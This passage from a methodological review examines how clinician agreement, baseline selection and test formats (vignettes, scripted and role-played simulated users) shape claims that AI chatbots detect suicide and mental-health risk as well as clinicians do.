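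The clinicians were rating chatbots, so their ratings contain little information about whether clinicians agree on who is at risk. Only 4 of 270 ratings on detecting risk faulted a chatbot for missing it, while 144 of 270 on confirming risk faulted the chatbot for failing to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. The clinicians mostly had to agree on what the chatbot did once risk was apparent, which is fairly easy to see in a transcript. They also rated the simulated user's level of risk. Of these 208 ratings, 149 (72%) matched the level the designers had assigned, and 53 of the other 59 were lower. Either the clinicians underestimated the risk or the simulated users failed to convey it.

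With GPT-4o as the model judge, alpha against the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, and three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. This does not show that the judge was more consistent than the clinicians, whose alpha with one another was 0.77, because the majority view of three clinicians is more stable than the view of one. The GPT-4o judge disagreed with individual clinicians in 232 of 1,350 pairs, about as often as the clinicians disagreed with one another (229).

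The judges were less impressive on the most serious failures. Of the 106 items with a consensus rating of high potential for harm, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 82 (77%) and GPT-5.2, the most sensitive judge, caught 90 (85%). To know whether clinicians would have done better, someone would have to score each clinician against the others using the leave-one-out method described earlier.

Spring Health paid for the validation study and employed the raters, and all the authors work for the company and hold equity in it. The raters trained together and got feedback after every 30 conversations, and one had helped write the profiles of the simulated users. Bentley and colleagues warn that the raters' shared culture and guidelines may have inflated their agreement. The conversations and ratings are public, so outsiders can recalculate the agreement, but testing whether 0.77 holds outside the company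 would require clinicians from elsewhere.

### What other panels found

Psychiatrists agreed much less in another study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages. After a 90-minute calibration session, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the scores due to real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Alpha across all eight qualities was 0.15.

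The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies concerning suicide and self-harm than about most others. Individual scores differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal ideation, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD.

The lowest alpha, −0.20, was for whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this, and explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues see this as an irreducible conflict of values.

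The VERA-MH rubric settles the same conflict by listing as "suboptimal" any failure to remind the user that the chatbot is an AI. Raters who follow the rubric will agree on that score whatever they think themselves. This probably accounts for part of the gap between the two studies, though the Spring Health raters also shared an employer. Agreement under a detailed rubric shows that clinicians can apply the same rules, but it is only weak evidence that they would choose those rules. If a developer claims that its system matches what clinicians would do in their own practice, the lower figures are more relevant.

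OpenAI's own figures are hard to place between these two because they are raw agreement, not corrected for chance. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a model's reply was desirable, and describes this as "fair inter-rater reliability". Those percentages correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians called half the replies undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they called a fifth undesirable. OpenAI chose hard conversations, so undesirable replies may have been common, which would favor the higher range.

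In two other studies, clinicians judged the person instead of the chatbot. For the Reddit benchmark from Krishnan and colleagues, three psychiatrists graded the severity of 20 posts, with quadratically weighted kappas of 0.94 to 0.96. This weighting gives partial credit for near misses, so a disagreement of one level counts a ninth as much as one of three levels. Each pair of psychiatrists differed on two or three posts, always by one level. If the 20 posts had the same mix of levels as the whole benchmark, unweighted kappa would be about 0.79 to 0.86.

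That agreement is still high, especially as the psychiatrists had no joint training. But they all worked in the same hospital department, and 20 posts is a very small sample. Even with no disagreement of more than one level in the sample, the rule of three allows for such disagreements on up to 15% of posts. One psychiatrist labeled the other 496 posts. Krishnan and colleagues claim only that clinicians other than the rubric's author can follow it.

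Agreement was lower in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), in which two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology graded the severity of 94 messages to chatbots. The trainees chose the same level for 59 messages (63%), a kappa of 0.51. They were within one level of each other on 89, and giving credit for near misses raises kappa to 0.68. Both trainees belonged to the research team and helped write the safety rules, so unfamiliarity with the task does not explain their disagreements.

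Psychiatrists have long had trouble agreeing with one another. In the field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder, as Jafari and colleagues note. A kappa of 0.5 for chatbot messages looks fairly ordinary beside that range, and the upper end shows that psychiatrists can agree well on some questions. The comparison is imperfect, because diagnosing a disorder differs from judging immediate danger and prevalence also affects these kappas.

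### Does disagreement mean that nobody could know?

Another team had five clinical experts independently label 200 segments of real conversations with a mental health chatbot for suicide and crisis risk. The team gave one language model five sets of instructions, each more sensitive to risk than the last, and compared its answers with the experts' consensus. As the instructions became more sensitive, the share of at-risk segments that the model missed fell from 87% to 0%, while false alarms rose. Most of the model's errors were on segments on which the experts disagreed. The team concluded that these errors mostly reflect irreducible uncertainty rather than failures of the model.

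Errors would cluster in the same way for other reasons. Suppose each of the five experts has a 99% chance of being right about an easy segment and a 60% chance with a hard one. The majority would then almost never be wrong on easy segments, but would be wrong on about 32% of hard ones. A model that was right every time would appear to make nearly all its errors on the disputed segments, because nearly all the wrong labels are there. A poor model that recognizes plain statements but misses hints would also make its errors there, since some of the experts miss hints too. Those would be ordinary failures that a better model could avoid.

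Different alarm thresholds could also produce the pattern. Experts who agree about how worrying a segment is may still split if one flags at mild suspicion and another only at strong suspicion. Changing the model's sensitivity likewise changes which moderately worrying segments it flags. A high threshold probably explains many of the misses at the least sensitive setting, because the experts had concluded from the same text that these segments showed risk. The fall in misses to 0% is weaker evidence that the model can recognize every case, since a model told to flag everything would also miss none.

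The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed in a consistent direction. One of them scored replies higher than a particular colleague did in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. If the replies were simply hard to judge, each of the two should have given the higher score about equally often. Jafari and colleagues call the disagreement irreducible, but they mean that the psychiatrists hold different standards, and test designers can settle that by adopting one standard. Choosing a standard does not remove uncertainty about what a user intends.

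Even that uncertainty may exist only because the clinicians are reading an excerpt. Those who disagree over the message about the tablets cannot find out how many the user has or what they are for, but the chatbot can ask. One more question might settle a case that five experts cannot settle from a transcript, so their disagreement is a weak reason to excuse a chatbot that didn't ask.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same experts to assess the disputed segments again some weeks later, without seeing their earlier answers. Experts who give the same answers and still disagree with one another probably have different standards. Experts who change their answers more likely faced an ambiguous text or were careless the first time. Researchers could then add the rest of the conversation, or an interview with the user, and see whether the experts converge. Without such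 checks, the clustering shows that the model had trouble with the same segments as the experts, which is useful to know but isn't a reason to excuse the model's errors.

### What to do with disputed cases

A majority vote is the simplest way to turn several opinions into one label, but it can overrule the only clinician who noticed the risk, as with the message about the tablets. The result can also mostly reflect one person's ratings. In the VERA-MH validation, 113 items split two to one, and the psychologist was outvoted on only 7 of them. If the three raters had been outvoted equally often, each would have been outvoted on about 38. The psychologist also decided the one three-way split. The "consensus" therefore matched the psychologist's own rating on 443 of 450 items, so the judge's alphas of 0.81 against the consensus and 0.80 against the psychologist are nearly the same measurement.

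Adjudication resolves each disagreement between raters through discussion, a further opinion or an agreed rule. It can correct oversights, since a clinician who missed a sentence will usually change the rating once a colleague points it out. It can also leave the decision to one person. Lyu and colleagues had full agreement on 41 of their 94 messages and settled 52 by a rule of deference agreed in advance, so over half the labels depended on that rule. They then recalculated every result with the second rater's labels. No conclusion changed direction, but one error rate moved by 9.8 percentage points. A parity margin of five points would be meaningless when the choice of labels can move a result by nearly ten. This check requires no further work from clinicians once both sets of ratings exist.

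Graded labels preserve disagreement among clinicians. If three of five clinicians flag a user, the label is 0.6. Researchers can compare that label with the probability a system assigns, or count how many of the clinicians the system agrees with. They can also work out the highest agreement possible. In the VERA-MH data, a rater who sided with the majority on every item would reach that maximum, agreeing with 1,235 of the 1,350 individual ratings, or 91%. The GPT-4o judge agreed with 1,118, or 83%.

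A label of 0.6 may mean that three clinicians are cautious and two are not. It does not mean that the user has a 60% chance of being suicidal. An average can also represent nobody's opinion. Two of the psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues had average scores of 3.8 and 2.1 on the limits of a chatbot, and a target of about 3 would satisfy neither. Researchers who use graded labels should therefore also publish each clinician's ratings, so that readers can see whether the same person is always the strict one.

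Excluding disputed cases makes the results look best. Suppose that a system is right on 95% of 80 clear cases and 60% of 20 disputed ones. Its accuracy is 88% on all 100, but 95% if the researchers drop the disputed cases. The clinicians' own scores rise even more. If the VERA-MH team had kept only the 336 unanimous items, each clinician would have scored 100% and alpha would have been 1, with no change in anyone's ratings. Exclusion also changes what the test covers, because the replies that the psychiatrists disagreed on most included many about suicide and self-harm. Results on the unanimous cases are still worth reporting separately, because disagreement among clinicians can't explain a system's failures there, but the main result has to include the disputed cases.

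## How well clinicians detect risk, and which clinicians to compare with

When researchers score clinicians against a study's labels, the results vary widely. In one British hospital study, trainee psychiatrists gave a high-risk rating to only 12% of the patients who later harmed themselves again. The eight clinicians Kalinich and colleagues tested averaged an F1 of 0.86 at noticing suicidal statements in transcripts. Most of that difference comes from the task. But even on a single task, the score depends on which clinicians the researchers recruit and what they allow the clinicians to do, and these choices can determine whether an AI system appears to match them.

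### Predicting self-harm and suicide

Woodford, Spittal and colleagues, in *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm*, pooled eight evaluations with a total of 22,499 predictions. Clinicians at general or psychiatric hospitals sorted patients into risk groups by their own judgment, without a scoring tool. Researchers checked which patients harmed themselves or attempted suicide during follow-up periods of up to two years. The clinicians' pooled sensitivity was 31% and their specificity 85%. Of the patients they rated high risk, 22% went on to harm themselves, compared with about 14% of all patients, so the rating added little information beyond the overall rate.

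The pooled sensitivity of 31% depends heavily on the cutoff for high risk. Several studies had a medium category, which Woodford and colleagues counted as low risk. One study instead merged medium with high, so two-thirds of its cases counted as high risk. Its sensitivity was 85% and its specificity was 38%. That study supplied nearly half of the repeat self-harm in the review. Adding up the counts from all eight evaluations gives a sensitivity of 52%, which falls to about 24% without that study. The pooled estimate weights the studies more evenly, but its confidence interval still runs from 18% to 50%.

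One profession can look better than another at detecting risk because it rates more patients high risk. In a British study from 2005, emergency department staff rated a fifth of patients high risk and caught 32% of those who harmed themselves again. Mental health staff rated about a tenth high risk and caught 17%. High-risk ratings from the two groups were right about equally often (21% and 20%), so the gap came mostly from how often each group used the rating. A developer who chose the mental health staff as the baseline would have a far easier sensitivity target than one who chose the emergency staff.

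Treatment after a high-risk rating may have prevented some self-harm, but Woodford and colleagues doubt that this changed the results much. Many patients don't attend the care they are offered, and even the most effective therapy reduced repeat self-harm by only about ten percentage points. Allowing for an effect of that size would raise the share of high-risk ratings that were right from 22% to about a third at most.

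Statistical models may predict suicide better than clinicians do, but the evidence is inconclusive. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) pooled 102 attempts to sort people by their risk of dying by suicide, about ten of which relied on clinical judgment. It compared methods by the odds ratio, which is the odds of suicide in the high-risk group divided by the odds in the lower-risk group. The odds ratio was 4.7 for clinical judgment (confidence interval 2.1 to 10.9) and 11.6 for machine learning (6.0 to 22.3), but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the models, because the review covered exploratory studies, in which researchers test a model on the same records they fit it to.

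In a newer review of 53 studies, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) conclude that the algorithms do no better than older risk questionnaires. In cohort studies, which follow everyone in a defined group to see who comes to harm, the algorithms identified 46% of people who later went to hospital for self-harm, with a specificity of 95%. In case-control studies, which compare people who harmed themselves with a selected group who did not, they identified 82%.

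The patients were too different for the cohort figures (46% and 95%) to show that algorithms outperform the clinicians (31% and 85%). Woodford's clinicians were judging people already in hospital for self-harm or psychiatric illness, whereas only six of the 53 machine learning studies concerned people with a history of self-harm, and 24 covered the general population or general patients. A past suicide attempt is one of the most useful warning signs in a general population, but it can't distinguish between patients who have nearly all made one. Consistent with this, Corke and colleagues found that prediction was weaker among people who had come to hospital after self-harm.

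A fair comparison tests clinicians and algorithms on the same patients. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) compared three sources of prediction for 1,818 psychiatric patients at the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The treating clinician estimated each patient's chance of attempting suicide within one month and within six months. The patient completed a 25-minute questionnaire on a tablet, and an algorithm scored the patient's past medical records. The team then used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well each source separated patients who made an attempt from those who did not.

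| Source | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Medical records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Patient's own answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| All three combined | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The clinicians and the records are too close to rank, given standard errors of about 0.04. Over six months, the patients' own answers were clearly more informative than the clinicians' estimates, and adding those estimates to the answers did not improve the prediction. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the question, because clinicians had to estimate the risk if the patient went untreated, and many of these patients presumably got treatment.

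### Recognizing depression, and why these rates don't carry over to chat

Primary care doctors have an easier job in one respect, because they are looking for depression that is already present. Even so, they often miss it. *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care* (2009) pooled 41 studies that checked doctors' diagnoses against an interview and found that doctors identified 47% of depressed patients. In the 19 studies that also counted false alarms, sensitivity was 50% and specificity 81%. Doctors did better when they could reassess a patient over 3 to 12 months. *A multimodal approach to depression diagnosis*, a 2025 paper on machine learning in primary care, cites these figures as a reason to build better tools.

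Detection rates also depend on what counts as detection. Doctors in the 2009 review recorded depression in the notes of only 34% of depressed patients. *Assessing and predicting adolescent and early adulthood common mental disorders* compared interviews of 3,084 British 17- and 18-year-olds with their primary care records. The records identified 3.7% of the depressed teenagers when only a current, treated diagnosis counted, and 24.3% when any current diagnosis, symptom or treatment counted. Some of the teenagers not identified may never have raised the subject with a doctor. Detection rates are lower still in poorer countries. *Under detection of depression in primary care settings* found that doctors detected no cases in four of twelve country reports, and fewer than 12% in another five.

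None of these rates is a baseline for noticing suicidal ideation that someone has stated in a chat. If a developer used the 31% from the self-harm studies as "clinician performance", a chatbot that noticed only half of the users who wrote about wanting to die would seem to beat clinicians comfortably. Yet even with no false alarms, its F1 would be 0.67, well below the 0.86 that Kalinich's clinicians averaged on that kind of task.

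The hospital clinicians scored badly because they had to predict what a patient would do in the coming months, which the patient often didn't know either. The primary care doctors were looking for depression rather than suicide risk, often in patients who had come about something else, and many depressed patients are not suicidal. A clinician who reads the message about the tablets has neither problem, because they only need to notice evidence that is already in the text.

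### Six clinicians and GPT-4 at Brightside

The Brightside study is more useful as a model for such comparisons because the clinicians and the software read the same texts. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the result is now only of historical interest, but the published data show unusually clearly how much such a result depends on the choice of clinicians.

Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction*, used what 460 patients had written about their feelings when they joined the service. Of these patients, 140 reported suicidal thoughts with a specific plan when they joined, 120 first reported them later, after two months on average, and 200 never reported suicidal thoughts. The reference standard was the patient's answers to the suicide question on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and to a follow-up question about plans.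 The sample left out patients who had suicidal thoughts but never a plan. They would probably have been the hardest to classify, so all the scores are likely to be higher than they would be among ordinary intake patients.

Three of the clinicians were psychiatrists with 18 to 30 years of experience, and three were psychologists with 10 to 23. They predicted which patients would report a suicide plan, first from the text alone and then knowing whether the patient had ever attempted suicide. They received no training and had two weeks to finish, but spent about three hours on average on the whole set, or 23 seconds per patient. GPT-4 got the same question along with step-by-step instructions, a list of risk indicators and three worked examples with the correct answers.

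The table shows the results from the text alone, for the 140 patients who had a plan when they joined and the 200 who never reported suicidal thoughts. The last row shows the results of a rule that doesn't use the text and flags anyone who reports a past attempt.

| | Plans identified (of 140) | Sensitivity | False alarms (of 200) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 (psychiatrist) | 82 | 59% | 40 | 80% |
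| Clinician 2 (psychiatrist) | 45 | 32% | 11 | 95% |
| Clinician 3 (psychiatrist) | 92 | 66% | 62 | 69% |
| Clinician 4 (psychologist) | 55 | 39% | 17 | 92% |
| Clinician 5 (psychologist) | 82 | 59% | 38 | 81% |
| Clinician 6 (psychologist) | 88 | 63% | 44 | 78% |
| Average clinician | 74 | 53% | 35 | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 87 | 62% | 59 | 71% |
| Past attempt only | 55 | 39% | 14 | 93% |

GPT-4 was more sensitive than the average clinician, but Clinician 6 had higher sensitivity and specificity than GPT-4, identifying one more patient with 15 fewer false alarms. The clinicians' average sensitivity is low mainly because Clinicians 2 and 4 rarely answered yes. If Brightside had recruited only the other four, they would have averaged 61% sensitivity and 77% specificity, and GPT-4's advantage in sensitivity would have almost disappeared. With only six clinicians, the average is a very uncertain estimate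 of how clinicians in general would perform.

Averaging also makes the clinicians look slightly less skilled than they were. A ROC curve bows upward, so the midpoint between a clinician who flags few patients and one who flags many falls below the curve they share. The average clinician identified 53% of the plans and raised false alarms on 18% of the other patients. A straight line between Clinicians 4 and 5 passes through about 56% at the same false alarm rate.

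The six clinicians could also have worked as a panel. Lee and colleagues don't score one, but its results can be calculated from their counts of patients whom at least one, two, three or more clinicians judged correctly. A panel that flagged a patient whenever at least two clinicians did would have identified 91 plans with 53 false alarms, slightly better than GPT-4 on both measures. A panel that required three votes would have identified 80 plans with 31 false alarms. The differences between GPT-4 and the two-vote panel are small enough to be chance, but they are in the opposite direction from those in the comparison with the average clinician.

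The past-attempt rule identified as many plans as Clinician 4 and more than Clinician 2, and its overall accuracy (71%) was about the same as the average clinician's (70%). A system could therefore match some very experienced clinicians on this task by reading a single answer on a form. This is a reason to include a simple rule in any comparison, since matching clinicians is not much of an achievement if the rule matches them too.

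When the clinicians learned about past attempts, they improved on both measures, to an average of 59% sensitivity and 86% specificity, whereas GPT-4 gained sensitivity at the cost of specificity. (The paper's abstract gives GPT-4's sensitivity here as 59%, which is the clinicians' figure. The results table has the right one, 84%.)

GPT-4's false alarms rose from 59 to 98 when the researchers added a sentence to each text saying either that the patient had attempted suicide before or that they never had. Only 14 of the 200 patients without suicidal thoughts had made an attempt, so at least 25 of the new false alarms must have come from patients whose text now ended with a denial. The increase seems to come from how GPT-4 received the information, since the mere mention of suicide apparently made it more likely to flag a patient. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* discusses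 the general problem that differences in how people and machines receive a task can distort a comparison of their abilities.

Even this study doesn't provide a baseline for noticing stated ideation. GPT-4 found an explicit mention of suicide, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in only 38 of the 140 texts from patients with a plan, so for most of them the readers had to guess from other signs. In 42 of the texts, GPT-4 found no risk indicator. The clinicians still identified 22% of those patients on average, compared with 5% for GPT-4, while raising false alarms on 7% of the comparable texts from patients without suicidal thoughts. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4, because the texts were chosen based on its own output, but it suggests that some of the clinicians noticed signs that weren't on the list of indicators.

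### From school staff to suicide specialists

RAND's study of how well language models judge replies to suicidal patients, described in the first section, shows the effect of the comparison group even more starkly. The test, called SIRI-2, has existed since 1997, and many professional groups have taken it. McBain compared three models from 2024 with these earlier scores. A lower score means closer agreement with suicide specialists. These are some of the groups:

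| Group or model | SIRI-2 score |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible score | 12.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 |
| Master's-level counselors after training, US | 41.0 |
| Clinical psychology doctoral students, US | 45.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45.7 |
| Crisis-line volunteers, Belgium | 47.5 |
| Clinical psychologists, Japan | 48.8 |
| General practitioners, Belgium | 51.1 |
| School staff before training, US | 52.9 |
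| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 |
| Master's-level counselors before training, US | 54.7 |
| Psychiatrists, Italy | 55.7 |
| General practitioners, Italy | 91.1 |

Gemini did slightly worse than untrained school staff and slightly better than psychiatrists, so a press release could have accurately reported either comparison. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) reported the comparison with school staff, which was more cautious. ChatGPT did better than the American counselors did before their training course and worse than they did afterward.

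Italian psychiatrists presumably know more about suicide than American school staff do, so something besides expertise must affect these scores. Translation, local clinical habits and each study's recruitment are plausible causes. General practitioners in Italy and Belgium do much the same job, yet their scores differ by 40 points, more than twice the gap between the best and worst models. The groups also took the test in different countries over more than two decades, and none took it alongside the models. The table is therefore good evidence that the choice of comparison group matters, but much weaker evidence about which group a given model resembles.

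It also can't show how a model compares with an individual suicide specialist. The minimum score of 12.9 belongs to an imaginary rater who agrees as closely as possible with the specialists' average. A real specialist would disagree with colleagues on some items and score higher. Claude scored nearly 24 points above that minimum, but without the specialists' individual scores, we can't tell whether a typical specialist would have done better.

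### Choosing the clinicians

Researchers in other fields have published guidance on human baselines, and most of it applies here. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022), Cowley, Natter and colleagues criticize studies that claim a machine has beaten people without reporting how many people took part or how skilled they were. One claim about image classification relied on a single person. They recommend giving people and software the same or closely matched cases, recruiting participants with relevant expertise, reporting how much participants vary, and excluding members of the research team.

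*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons. Under it, developers should report who the human participants were, how they were recruited and what they scored, explain any differences between their test and the AI's, and say how they were helped to perform at their best. The last item is easy to overlook. Developers often work hard on a model's instructions, but a clinician given only a yes-or-no question gets no such help.

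This guidance mostly covers how to run and report a comparison. Which clinicians to recruit depends on what the developer wants to claim. Claiming that software is as good as a psychiatrist requires comparing it with psychiatrists. If the software will take over work that crisis-line volunteers or a company's trained reviewers now do, those people are the more relevant comparison, whatever their qualifications. The claim should name the group, since "clinicians" could mean anyone from a trainee to a suicide specialist.

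Profession and seniority may matter less than differences between individual clinicians. At Brightside, the psychiatrists averaged 52% sensitivity and 81% specificity, and the psychologists 54% and 84%. The psychiatrists alone ranged from 32% to 66% in sensitivity. All six had at least ten years of experience, so a long career didn't make them consistent. Researchers who can afford more clinician hours will often learn more about clinicians in general by recruiting more of them than by giving the same few more cases.

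What a clinician baseline measures depends on whether the clinicians were trained for the task. On SIRI-2, a training course improved the counselors' score by almost 14 points, more than the 9-point gap between Claude and ChatGPT. Clinicians who have studied the definitions, seen worked examples and had feedback on practice cases show how well people can do the task, while clinicians without that preparation are closer to ordinary practice. Both baselines are legitimate, but comparing a carefully instructed model with unprepared clinicians favors the model.

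The clinicians' average performance is the right comparison if the alternative to the software is whichever clinician is on duty, provided that the clinicians use similar thresholds. A panel is the right comparison if a team would otherwise make the decision. The best clinician is a demanding standard that is attractive when lives are at stake, but if researchers pick the top scorer after seeing the results, that person's score will partly reflect luck. They should choose the best clinician on one set of cases and measure that person's performance on another. Whichever comparison a study uses for its main result, it should publish every clinician's sensitivity and specificity, as the Brightside team did.

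### Time, information and the freedom to ask

Clinicians who spend 23 seconds on a patient are not working as they would in a clinic. Cowley and colleagues also advise researchers to avoid needless fatigue unless it is part of what they want to study. A fast pace may be realistic when the study is about software that will sort a long queue of flagged messages, because human reviewers would have to work quickly too. If the study makes a claim about clinical judgment, the clinicians should have as long as they want, and the study should report how long they took.

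The clinicians and the AI should also have matching information, in one of two senses. Both can see only the text, which isolates the skill of reading it. Or each can have what it would have in use, which for a clinician might include the patient's history, voice and earlier visits. A text-only test suits a classifier that scans transcripts, but it can't show that the classifier is as good as a clinician who meets the patient, because clinicians in the test lack much of the information they normally use.

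The most important thing a fixed transcript removes is the clinician's chance to ask questions. In the Boston study, the best single source of information was patients' answers to the questions they were asked. Without the chance to ask, a clinician who is unsure has to guess, and may do worse than a system that guesses slightly better.

A fixed transcript can also make a chatbot look as good as clinicians at detecting risk, because the clinicians can't ask the questions it failed to ask. Suppose a chatbot receives the message about the tablets, never asks about them and misses the danger. Clinicians who read the transcript don't have the user's answer either, and several of them may miss the danger too. If so, the study would record parity, although the chatbot's failure to ask caused both misses. To find out whether a chatbot detects risk as well as clinicians do, researchers have to let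 the clinicians hold their own conversations with the same users, or with people playing them.

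## Vignettes, simulated users and real conversations as test material

Clinicians can question a simulated user if whoever plays the part is free to improvise, but they can't question the user in a vignette (a short written case) or a log of a real conversation. The choice of material also affects how plainly users express their risk and how sure researchers can be of the right answer, so it can favor either the clinicians or the software.

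### Vignettes

A vignette writer, usually a clinician, chooses a level of risk and writes a case to match. Everyone who takes the test gets the same facts in the same words. Keskin, Park and Bozkurt (2026), in *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration*, gave 60 vignettes to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Twenty described distress without suicidal thoughts, twenty suicidal ideation without a plan, and twenty imminent risk. The model broadly adjusted its replies to the risk. It offered coping skills only in cases without suicidal risk, and its safety measures increased with the danger. But it failed to recognize suicidality in a vignette that only implied it.

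Researchers can't estimate how often the model misses hints from one failure. They would need dozens of vignettes that only imply the risk, and these are hard to write. If the hint is too faint, clinicians will disagree about the right answer, and if it is too obvious, nearly everyone will get it right.

Vignettes can favor models because the author has already done much of a clinician's work by gathering the facts into a few orderly sentences. People in distress leave things out, contradict themselves and mention the important fact last, and part of a clinician's skill is drawing out what matters. A model may also have seen a published vignette and its answer during training. But vignettes can favor clinicians too, because authors tend to include the warning signs that clinicians learn to look for.

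How people and models are asked to answer can matter as much as the case. In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's tool for health questions. They wrote 60 scenarios across 21 medical specialties, had three physicians set the correct urgency for each, and ran every scenario under 16 conditions. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the tool recommended less urgent care than the physicians did in more than half of the emergencies. Its alerts about the 988 crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to hurt themselves.

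Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the emergency figure rests on very few cases. It comes from 33 failures in 64 responses to four vignettes, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma vignettes accounted for 28 of the failures. ChatGPT Health also had to answer with a letter from A to D and could not ask clarifying questions.

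Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the 60 vignettes to six other models and varied both the wording and the form of the answer. The table shows how often the answers fell within the urgency range the original study accepted, and how often the models under-triaged the four emergencies.

| Wording and answer | Acceptable urgency (60 vignettes) | Emergencies under-triaged (4 vignettes) |
|---|---|---|
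| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style message, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Every "under-triaged" free-text answer to a patient-style emergency message told the patient to get medical care the same day, and many said to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The language models that scored the answers put this advice in the category for care within 24 to 48 hours, one step below an emergency. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. The test scored these opening replies as final answers. The labels were also open to dispute, since a physician who reviewed 15 contested answers chose an urgency outside the original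 study's accepted range for nine of them.

Free text can also make models look better. In an earlier experiment by the same team, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for an asthma case in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. A comparison with clinicians should have both sides answer in the same form, and preferably repeat the test in another form. If clinicians tick a box while someone interprets the model's prose, the interpretation may produce part of the difference between them.

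This reply weakens the emergency figure but doesn't overturn the study. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and their results don't address its suicide alerts. Only six of the 60 vignettes concerned mental health, so the finding about alerts probably rests on few cases. That finding is still a serious warning, because a user who describes a method is usually in more danger than one who doesn't.

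Another concern with vignettes is that clinicians may not do in practice what they write on paper. For *Comparison of Vignettes, Standardized Patients, and Chart Abstraction*, Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2000) sent actors trained as patients to primary care doctors and gave the same doctors vignettes of the same cases. With the actors, the doctors did about 76% of what good care required, though their medical records showed only 66%. In the vignettes they included 71%, so on average they did slightly more in practice than they wrote on paper.

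That result supports vignettes less than it seems to, because the cases involved common physical illnesses and the doctors had to write down what they would ask before getting more information. A test that supplies the whole case and asks for a yes or no doesn't measure whether a clinician would have asked for that information. The result may also not hold for suicide, since writing "ask about suicidal thoughts" is easier than asking a stranger about them.

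### Simulated users

Simulated conversations can show how a chatbot behaves as a user reveals more. They differ mainly in how far the user can respond to the chatbot. In *DistressBench*, a test from the company Scale AI (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote the user's messages in advance, so they stay the same whatever the chatbot writes. The user sends one message in 299 of the 718 conversations and three in nearly all the others.

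A fixed script makes it easy to compare models, because every model gets the same messages. But the messages don't change in response to the replies, so a chatbot gains nothing by asking a good question. If it asks a user who has mentioned tablets how many there are, the next message might be about a wedding. Clinicians taking the test would have the same problem.

The 25 models tested in DistressBench met every criterion for recognizing the crisis in 36,337 scored conversations, but in 35.3% of those they missed at least one action that clinicians had specified for getting the user help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these failures and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help. The remaining 5.5% correspond to about 2% of all the conversations in which a model had recognized the crisis.

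Part of the gap comes from a rule that only the chatbot's last reply counts. In 18% of the failures, that reply gave the user no way to reach human help, although some of those chatbots had offered one earlier. Rein and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that users experience the reply they actually receive, but real users can also reread the earlier replies.

The recognition scores are uncertain too, because clinicians agreed less about recognition than about any of the other six qualities. Nobody had specified whether a reply must name the distress or could show awareness of it in some other way. Llama 4 Maverick, the lowest-scoring model, met only 20% of the recognition criteria. Rein and colleagues take this to mean that the model often failed to recognize the crisis, but some of its replies may have taken the danger into account without naming it.

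DistressBench has no clinician baseline. The reference replies scored 98.7%, compared with 88.4% for the best model, but the clinicians who revised them could see the scoring criteria, and a language model had drafted most of the replies. Clinicians who answered without seeing the criteria would also miss some of them. To find out how many, Scale AI would have to give clinicians only the user's messages.

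In mPACT, a test from the company mpathic, clinicians play the user and can react to what the chatbot writes. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Trained clinicians also scored the replies. The six models generally handled explicit risk better than subtle signs. According to GeekWire, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled obvious signs well but was weaker on early warnings, which fits the failure Keskin and colleagues found. Eating disorders were harder for every model. When one user mentioned adding a laxative to a smoothie, a chatbot called it a "smart mom move" and asked for the brand.

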